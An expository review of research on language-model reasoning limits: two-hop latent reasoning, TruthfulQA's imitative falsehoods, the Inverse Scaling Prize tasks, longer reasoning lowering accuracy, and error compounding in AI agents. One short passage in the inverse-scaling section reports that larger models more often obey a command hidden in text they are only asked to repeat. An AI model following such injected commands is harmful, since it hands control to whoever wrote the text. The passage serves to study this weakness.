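In June 2024, Treutlein and colleagues published *Connecting the Dots*, with results that neither claim would have led one to expect. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about each one's distance and direction from other cities. These other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed which city a code name stood for. The researchers also added noise to the distances so the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

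When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time without any chain of thought. They could also use the city's identity to answer questions about its food, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries. These questions take two steps, because the model has to work out where the city is before it can choose a dish.

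In another task, the models learned 19 functions from separate input-output pairs. They could write a definition for most of the simple ones, such as $x + 14$, but had trouble with more complex ones. They could also find the input for a given output, although in training they had only seen inputs followed by outputs. But when they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

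A third task used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers used the probabilities that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave to tell which of the two coins each model had trained on, and were right in 22 of 24 cases.

The loss helps explain why this worked. Each code name appeared in about 5,000 statements, and representing City 50337 as Paris makes all the statements about it easier to predict. So training rewards the inference directly, even though no document states the result. Training on two separate facts about Russ and Hay doesn't reward connecting them in this way.

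GPT-3.5 did worse with in-context reasoning on all five of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The comparison favored fine-tuning, because it used thousands of examples and the researchers had chosen tasks that would show off out-of-context inference. They also warned that out-of-context inference was unreliable and unlikely to matter yet for safety in practice. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

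### The "Two-Hop Curse" and its revision

In November 2024, Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested the question about Russ's spouse in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They invented 693 sets of two people and a city, and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on both facts from each set in separate documents. For 450 of the sets, training also included the combined question, answered both with and without reasoning steps, so the models had practised combining facts. The test used the other 243 sets.

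All four models recalled the separate facts and did well with a chain of thought. Without one, they scored no better than chance. The team could measure the loss in two of the models, where it was about the same on correct answers as on random ones, so there was no sign of partial learning.

The team then forced the first facts into the earlier layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into later ones, which did not help. Even without this change, accuracy should have been around 50% if layer order were the only problem, because about half the pairs would have been in the right order by chance. The team also added a loss term that rewarded the network for representing the bridge internally. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

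Balesni and colleagues tested nine models on real facts, using only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0% in about half of the question categories when it answered without a chain of thought. The researchers concluded that "LLMs lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning", meaning reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation.

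Balesni and colleagues' revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reaches a different conclusion, that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It adds an experiment in which only the first fact is invented. Llama 3 learned, for example, that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. Because the first facts were invented, the model couldn't have memorised the answers. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly, about a third of the rate expected if it always combined the facts it could recall.

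Both versions also found that Llama 3 could combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning. If a document says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, the loss includes a term for predicting "Showing" from text that already contains "Russ", so the model can learn to link Russ to Showing directly.

The model could also combine facts in its prompt, even with ten other sets of facts mixed in, though this too is unreliable. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises. A three-layer Transformer trained on the task also guessed at first, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so training can teach a model to ignore the distractions.

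### Why some facts combine and others don't

Real facts often appear together in training documents. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because so many texts mention it alongside her name. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that memorisation explains much, but not all, of models' success on real facts.

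Scale can't be the whole explanation either. Larger models did better in the chatbot experiments, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at finding hidden cities. But GPT-4o failed completely on Russ and Hay, while the much smaller Llama 3 had some success with Scala.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, proposed that pretraining builds mechanisms for using facts, which can then work on new facts too. For example, a model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo can predict that people in his city speak Japanese. They suggest that fine-tuning stores the new fact by changing some parts of the network, while other parts, trained earlier, look it up and process the result. Pretraining would have taught the model the link from Tokyo to Japanese, but it could not have taught the link from Hay to Showing.

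Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more exact condition in a small model. They trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols. Training included every single fact, but only some of them also appeared in two-step questions. The model then had to answer new combinations:

| First fact used in two-step training questions | Second fact used in them | Result on new combinations |
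|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The result depended on the second fact. To complete "Hay was born in", a network can find the birthplace, Showing, in its lower layers, and the upper layers only have to pass the answer on. In the two-step question, the lower layers are used to identify Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace. They have never learned to do this for a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

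This could explain the result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Pretraining text probably uses facts about Scala in many ways, including as the second step of an inference, whereas the training data never used the birthplaces in the 243 test sets as a second step. Consistent with this, a participant in an online discussion of the revised paper reported that learning to answer such two-step questions took about twice as many parameters as learning the single facts. A model may have to store a fact twice to use it as both a first and a second step.

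Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so the model used the same layers twice. With this change, it succeeded on all four kinds of combination. The result supports the reasoning behind the 2023 suggestion about recurrent models, which was similar, although that suggestion concerned reversing facts rather than combining them.

Changing the training data can also work. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small models learned to combine facts in artificial data once training included examples that mapped each bridge to itself. Examples of this kind, which seem to contain no information, later helped Llama 3.2 reverse facts.

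### Saying a fact and using it

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a different fault, in the bridge. He fine-tuned models on new facts, for instance that someone was now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, but they often named the old country's head of state or just answered "Japan".

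Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggested in 2024 that a network might represent Hay one way when it is about to output the name and another way when it reads the name in a question. The first representation might not help it look up Hay's birthplace. To test for such a mismatch, Shi replaced the model's internal state at the bridge with its state when reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 from between 21% and 28% to about 54%.

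He then built the correction into training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state after a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e$ is the original model's state when it reads "Japan". The term is zero when the two match. A further term kept other people's citizenship unchanged. These are the scores on 213 two-step questions, without a chain of thought:

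| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Shi found that the second step worked but the bridge was wrong. His second facts were real ones that the models had learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues used second facts that had appeared only on their own, and found that the bridge was right but the second step was missing. This difference in the facts can account for the apparent contradiction between the results. The invented facts about Russ and Hay may have suffered from both problems.

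### Do fine-tuning tests understate what models can do?

Fine-tuning experiments probably understate how well models combine facts learned in pretraining. In Shi's experiments, models combined facts from pretraining over half the time, but facts from ordinary fine-tuning only 30% of the time. Berglund and colleagues had warned in 2023 that their small, repetitive training sets might make models look worse than they were, though they added that a larger and more varied set could also make the right fact harder to retrieve.

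But fine-tuning doesn't explain every failure. Zhang's model failed even though it was trained from scratch, and Allen-Zhu and Li's could not use facts learned in its first phase of training. Tests on real facts have the opposite bias, because shortcuts can make a model look more capable than it is.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides the facts a model knows well into "active" facts, which support further inferences in a given task, and "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. Facts were more likely to be active if a simple linear function could read them from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor of which facts would be active than the model's ability to recall them, and it still helped after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared in text. So a single accuracy figure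 for two-step questions may combine very different results for active and inert facts.

### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** The broad claim that models can't use what they have merely read dates from late 2023, after the reversal curse. Researchers had already measured failures on two-step questions about real facts by then. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the complete failure on invented facts in 2024, so they had not predicted it. Their idea about the two forms of a bridge was also an explanation after the event, but it came before Shi's experiments on the bridge.

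2. **When did someone test it?** *Taken out of context* came out shortly before the broad claim, and *Connecting the Dots* about eight months after it. Feng and colleagues showed that models could combine a new fact with an old one in December 2024, a month after the first version of the two-hop paper. The experiments on small models and on the bridge came in 2025 and 2026.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The argument rests on the loss, which has no term for the combined question, and on data that keep the two facts apart. It also rests on the architecture, because a Transformer uses its layers in a fixed order. The tokenizer played no part in the main experiment, where every name was a single token in Llama 3.

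4. **What did the first test show?** The chatbot experiments showed a weak ability that depended on paraphrases and tended to grow with model size. The test on Russ and Hay showed no ability at all under its particular conditions, but its authors first drew a much wider conclusion than those conditions allowed.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The impossibility claim is false, since even an eight-billion-parameter model can combine an invented fact with a real one. The comparative claim, that using two facts together is harder than recalling each of them, still holds. In *Omanic* (2026), language models answered only about 60% of multi-step questions correctly without a chain of thought, even when they had answered every single step correctly on its own. Users of reasoning models will see this weakness less often, because those models write out the steps.

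## Repeating popular falsehoods, and tasks expected to worsen with scale

Most of the failures discussed so far involve something a model has seen too rarely or in the wrong form. A model can also get a question wrong because it has learned its training text well. Many web pages claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a model that predicts those pages accurately may make the same claim.

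Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods and argued that larger models should give more of them, even though larger models usually do better. In 2022 a public contest offered prizes for other tasks on which larger models do worse, a trend known as inverse scaling.

### Why a better predictor might be less truthful

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model gives a false answer. The first is that it has not learned a task well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A larger model should do better. The second is that the false answer is a likely continuation in the training text, which makes it an imitative falsehood. Because the cross-entropy loss does not depend on truth, learning the text better can make the false answer more probable.

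As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" in the training text mention bad luck and 40% are true. A small model might give the superstition a probability of only 10% and spread the rest over vague remarks. A larger model that has learned the frequencies gives it 60%. If the larger model always picks the most probable answer, it will state the superstition every time, not just 60% of the time. Lin and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token at each step. The smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

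The argument has a gap, because the loss depends on the probability of an answer given all the text before it. If that text looks like a careful reference work, a true answer is the better prediction, and a larger model may be better at recognising this. The standard prompt in these experiments consisted mostly of trivia questions with correct answers, so an ideal predictor might have given true answers too. The loss gives us good reason to expect models to repeat popular falsehoods in some contexts, but we can't tell from it whether larger models will do so more often.

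### Questions written to catch GPT-3

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly. They tested these on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, without testing them on the model first.

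They counted an answer as true if it made no false claim, so "I have no comment" was a true answer. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. These are GPT-3's results with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | True | True and informative | Truth score, all questions | Truth score, the 380 untried questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.330 | 0.378 |
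| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.209 | 0.284 |

The truth score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, showed a similar decline, from 43.6% true answers at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at six billion.

The best result came from the largest GPT-3 when it was prompted to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. 58% of its answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

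The small models looked truthful partly because their answers contained so little information. The share of answers that were both true and informative was a little higher for the largest GPT-3 than for the smallest. But vague answers can't explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse at choosing between true and false answers written in advance. No model did significantly better than chance on that task.

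### How much the filtering matters

Dropping the questions that the largest GPT-3 got right was bound to lower its score, so its 20% doesn't estimate how often it would repeat misconceptions in ordinary use. The filtering also distorts the comparison between sizes, because the questions that smaller models got right were not dropped in the same way.

The 380 untried questions avoid the direct form of this problem, though they are not fully independent of GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what kinds of questions it got wrong. GPT-3's truth score on them still fell as model size increased, from 0.378 to 0.284, although the largest model did slightly better than the second largest. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, fell from 0.384 to 0.287. So the filtering exaggerated the trend in GPT-3 but did not create it.

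Lin and colleagues also checked whether the models were failing for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on the altered questions. For example, the largest GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused much of the models' failure, though Lin and colleagues could not rule out every other weakness.

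The filtering most weakens the claim that the models would make these errors, because Lin and colleagues had already seen GPT-3 make many of them while they were writing the test. The claim about size is closer to a real prediction, because it follows from an argument they could have made beforehand and it held for models they had not used to choose the questions.

### Later models, and doubts about the test

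Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much. They expected more from combining scale with better prompts or further training, and later added results from other work that supported this. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was further trained on human preferences, did much better than GPT-3. So did WebGPT, which could search the web, and an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a helpful prompt.

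On the multiple-choice version, the largest models from Anthropic, the InstructGPT family and DeepMind's Gopher family began to improve with size again, but slowly. If the improvement had continued in a straight line, InstructGPT would have needed $10^{20}$ parameters to score 48%, compared with 95% for a person. However, Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

Anthropic's model still got worse with size without post-training, so post-training probably caused its reversal. Gopher's developers instead filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Its improvement suggests that better data can also help, which makes sense if the falsehoods come from the text. However, Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

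The test itself also has limitations. The human score comes from one person, who could look things up while most of the models could not. Lin and colleagues estimate that readers would disagree with their marking on 2% to 6% of questions, so small differences between models mean little. They also mark answers by literal truth. Asked for a reasonable defence against a vampire, GPT-3 suggested inviting the vampire in and staking them, which counted as false because vampires don't exist. Few people would be misled by that answer, but the models still did badly on the more practical subjects.

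A larger problem with testing current models is that the questions and answers have been public since 2021. A model could score well in 2026 because it memorised them or because its training targeted these particular myths. New questions about other misconceptions would be a better test.

### A prize for tasks that get worse

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes for important tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest ran from June to October 2022. It attracted 99 submissions over two rounds, according to McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers' report. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no grand or second prizes, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world. (Their announcement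 at the time, *inverse scaling prize second round winners*, gives a figure of over 80 unique submissions. Entrants could improve a first-round entry and submit it again, which may explain the difference.)

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of the trend:

| Likely cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462 |
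| Unwanted imitation: the model copies people's mistakes | 1 | Judge an argument of a kind that people often get wrong |
| Distractor task: the model does an easier, similar task | 4 | Answer a question containing "not" |
| Misleading examples: the examples in the prompt also fit a wrong rule | 2 | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples where every wise bet won |

Some of these causes follow less directly from next-token training than others. In the task about bets, the prompt gives ten correct examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question describes someone who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. The bet was worth $-0.94 \times 50 + 0.06 \times 5 = -\$46.70$ on average, so taking it was a bad decision. Larger models tended to approve of it because it won. Readers of the first-round announcement, *Inverse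 Scaling Prize*, objected that judging bets by their outcomes fits the examples equally well. One predicted that people would do badly too, but the organisers replied that their human checkers had agreed with all the intended answers.

The only example of unwanted imitation is also weak. Models had to judge whether arguments like this one are valid: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he doesn't have a dog; so he doesn't have a pet. Small models were right nearly 100% of the time and most larger ones nearly 0%. But "Yes" was the correct answer to every question in the set, so a small model could get full marks by always answering "Yes". The larger models' low scores may show only that they tended to answer "No".

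### One winning task in detail

The task called Memo Trap is closer to the argument from the loss. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu wrote prompts like this one:

> Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow

The model had to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". The organisers took the probability that it assigned to each word and rescaled the two to add up to 1. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

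| Model | "heavy" | "fonder" | Rescaled score for "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Large | 5% | 90% | 5/95 = 5% |

The large model in this example responds to the instruction at least a little, since it gives "heavy" a higher probability than the small model does. But it has also learned the proverb, which has a much bigger effect. Learning the proverb lowers the training loss, because "fonder" nearly always follows those words and instructions to change the ending are rare. The same kind of bias made GPT-4 turn "owl" into "own" when decoding ciphers.

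Human checkers agreed with the intended answer in every example they saw. Most families of models got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. One flaw in the task is that a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer quote that still ends in "heavy", but this seems unlikely to explain why accuracy fell so consistently.

### Reasoning or trial and error?

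On the entry form, the organisers asked entrants to explain why they expected larger models to do worse and to include a plot of GPT-3's results, so an entrant could have found the trend first and explained it afterwards. The organisers made this kind of search easy by giving entrants notebooks for testing models and, if needed, credits to pay for GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues do not report how many entrants reasoned from the training objective and how many searched by trial and error.

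Some winners gave reasons based on training. The Memo Trap team argued that larger models have more capacity to memorise common phrases. Another team predicted that larger models, having seen many more examples of commands being followed, would be more likely to obey a command hidden in text they should only repeat. These arguments are plausible, but the teams submitted them together with plots of their results, so they are weak evidence that anyone can find such failures by reasoning alone.

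The contest's one real test of prediction came when the organisers ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not use. Most of the winning trends appeared in most model families, so those trends were not peculiar to GPT-3. However, the organisers chose winners partly on the private-model results, and first-round entrants saw those results before resubmitting.

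### Larger models reverse some of the trends

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose without first falling on one, and fell on the other four.

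The term "U-shaped" can make the results sound better than they were. On four of the six tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues warn that the tasks are not solved, since even the best model often performed close to chance.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Take the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't process the format, so it does no better than chance. A medium-sized model links "beagle" to "dog" but misses the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than chance on such questions. A large enough model also accounts for the "not". This would explain why accuracy falls and then rises as models grow, but Wei and colleagues did not test it.

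GPT-4 reversed more of the trends. It was nearly perfect on the argument about John's pets, and it reached about 100% on the bets, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5. Before GPT-4 came out, at least one participant in the online discussion had expected further reversals. Another pointed out that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid this mistake, in which case scale would explain less of the improvement.

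These failures also depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the models. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, performance no longer simply declined with size on any of the four remaining tasks. With a chain of thought in the example, PaLM judged the arguments about pets almost perfectly at every size. On Memo Trap, a chain of thought raised accuracy in all but the smallest model.

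Post-training did not always help. In one task, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Performance fell more steeply with size in models fine-tuned on human feedback, even though that training was meant to make them follow instructions. Some of these models also performed worst on the task with hidden commands. On that task, copying accuracy rose with model size and then fell, as models became capable enough to carry out the command. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness would probably persist because ordinary training doesn't separate the developer's instructions from the user's text.

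### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A developer can also scale a model by letting it reason longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that this barely harmed accuracy on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, and they had to build new tasks to find clear declines.

In one of these, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

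Claude's decline is better evidence than R1's that longer reasoning causes some of the errors. R1's accuracy fell when Gema and colleagues let it choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. A confused model may write more, so confusion could have caused both the errors and the length. R1 showed no such decline when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, but Claude's accuracy fell under both methods.

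Familiar wording also caused errors. When the distractions made the question resemble a famous paradox, OpenAI's o3 did better as more distractions were added. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 returned to the simple question. Models make a similar mistake when they miss the plain answer to an altered riddle.

None of this follows from the cross-entropy loss, and training for reasoning may be the cause. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning brought no clear benefit to an audio model after standard reinforcement learning, and accuracy collapsed in the version without that training. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 77%. This kind of decline can therefore depend on what post-training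 rewards, and how accuracy changes with model size is a poor guide to how it will change with longer reasoning.

### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** Lin and colleagues published both claims in September 2021, together with their results. The claim that models repeat popular falsehoods came partly from watching GPT-3 do it. The claim that scale makes this worse had an independent argument behind it, but no dated statement from before the test. For the contest, the surviving explanations came with results already attached.

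2. **When did someone test it?** The first tests of TruthfulQA came with the claims, and newer models followed within months. The organisers of the contest tested its entries on private models in 2022. PaLM tested whether the trends would continue in November of that year, and GPT-4 did so in March 2023.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The error rests on the loss, which rewards accurate imitation, and on data that contain the falsehoods. The claim about scale needs the further premise that larger models learn the falsehoods faster than they learn when to avoid them. Nothing in the loss guarantees this. The tokenizer has no part in either claim.

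4. **What did the first test show?** It showed that models often gave false answers that people also give, on questions chosen to provoke them. It also showed a decline with size in several families of models, but the filtering and the small models' vague answers both made the decline look larger. The contest showed that such declines exist on other tasks. It could not show that they are common, because it asked people to look for them.

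5. **How does it stand in 2026?** That a pretrained model will repeat popular falsehoods in some contexts is still a sound expectation, because the loss has not changed. Post-training can suppress the error, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which human feedback reversed the trend with size. That scale will make such errors worse has failed as a general rule. It held over a limited range of sizes, and nobody had a reliable way to predict where it would stop. Memo Trap was the most stubborn case for GPT-4, but that result is from 2023 and may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

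## Errors that accumulate and answers that need planning

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and can't delete a token afterwards. Some critics argue that long answers must go wrong, because every token is another chance to make a mistake. Others argue that a model trained to predict the next token never learns to plan ahead. If either argument is right, the resulting errors should show up in any subject.

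### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the first argument as a formula in March 2023. In a Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the "tree" of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

This falls quickly as answers get longer:

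| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a developer cuts $e$, the chance of an error at each token, to a tenth, the model can write answers only ten times longer with the same reliability, such as ten paragraphs of a hundred tokens instead of one. LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller, but he thought that only a model that doesn't generate text one token at a time could escape the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he said in a talk at New York University that auto-regressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

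Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct but describes a real system only if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. The formula also holds only if the error rate stays the same throughout the answer.

### Independence, a constant rate and no recovery

The probability that a text contains no error can always be written as a product:

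$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the chance of going wrong at token $t$ if everything before it was right. This is true of any writer who works from beginning to end, including a person. LeCun's formula follows only if $e_t$ is the same at every token.

Many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has five difficult tokens, each with a 10% chance of error, and the rest have none. The answer is correct with probability $0.9^5 = 59\%$. Adding another 1,000 easy tokens would leave this probability at 59%. If every token instead had the original answer's average error rate of 0.05%, the 2,000-token answer would be correct with probability 37%.

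According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself. Earlier tokens can make a later error less likely or more likely. If a model has written 500 correct tokens about a subject, it probably knows the subject, so its next token is less likely than average to be wrong. But a mistake can also lead to more mistakes, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as exposure bias. This happens because a model always sees the correct earlier tokens in training, so it has had no practice at continuing from its own errors. These later mistakes don't affect the result of LeCun's formula, because it already counts an answer as wrong after the first error.

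The premise that a model can't recover is the weakest of the three. In a discussion of the post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter argued that a model that reasons in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each token, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of returning. In a long text, the probability of being on the right track settles at

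$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} = 91\%$$

Without recovery, it would go to zero. How much recovery helps depends on the task. A later correction doesn't help much if a reader needs every sentence to be true, but it does help if only the final answer matters, or if the model is writing a program that it can test and repair.

Models can recover from their errors, as GPT-4 sometimes did when it misspelled its steps on the cipher tasks. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a precursor of R1 had learned to recheck its steps during reinforcement learning, without human-written examples of this. Reinforcement learning also reduces exposure bias, because the model practises on text it has written itself. Recovery isn't reliable, though, and Gema and colleagues found tasks where longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

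### A half-life for AI agents

LeCun's formula doesn't give a value for $e$, so one can choose a value that fits almost any single result. A better test is to measure how success declines as tasks get longer.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It gives software tasks to AI agents, which are models with tools for working through many steps, and compares their success with the time skilled people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often seem to struggle more to string actions together than to carry out single steps, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

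Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model could explain METR's results. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, its success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive substance. For a task of length $t$ and a 50% horizon of $h$,

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 80% horizon is the length at which $S(t) = 0.8$:

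$$t = h \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32\,h$$

An agent with a constant failure rate should have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR's original figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

In February 2026, Toby Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. Written with the 50% horizon, it is

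$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller $k$ it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI agent, usually around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. These values imply the following success rates:

| Length of task | Constant rate | AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | People ($k = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
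| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and better on long ones. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so a decline alone doesn't show that generating one token at a time is the cause.

OpenAI's figures from its own research also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that agents succeeded in 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the probability of success, so the second figure should have been about 21%. However, the two groups may contain different kinds of work, and success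 ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

### Why the horizons are only a loose test

A falling failure rate across tasks doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through one task. Suppose an agent is given two kinds of task equally often and has a constant failure rate on each, with a half-life of one hour on the first kind and 16 hours on the second. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, well under a third as long. At longer lengths, nearly all its successes come from the second kind, so its overall success rate falls more slowly.

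METR's repeated runs suggest that a model's success depends heavily on the particular task. METR normally runs each task six times, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run were an independent coin toss, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64. GPT-5 evidently failed many of these tasks because it couldn't do them, not because it occasionally slipped.

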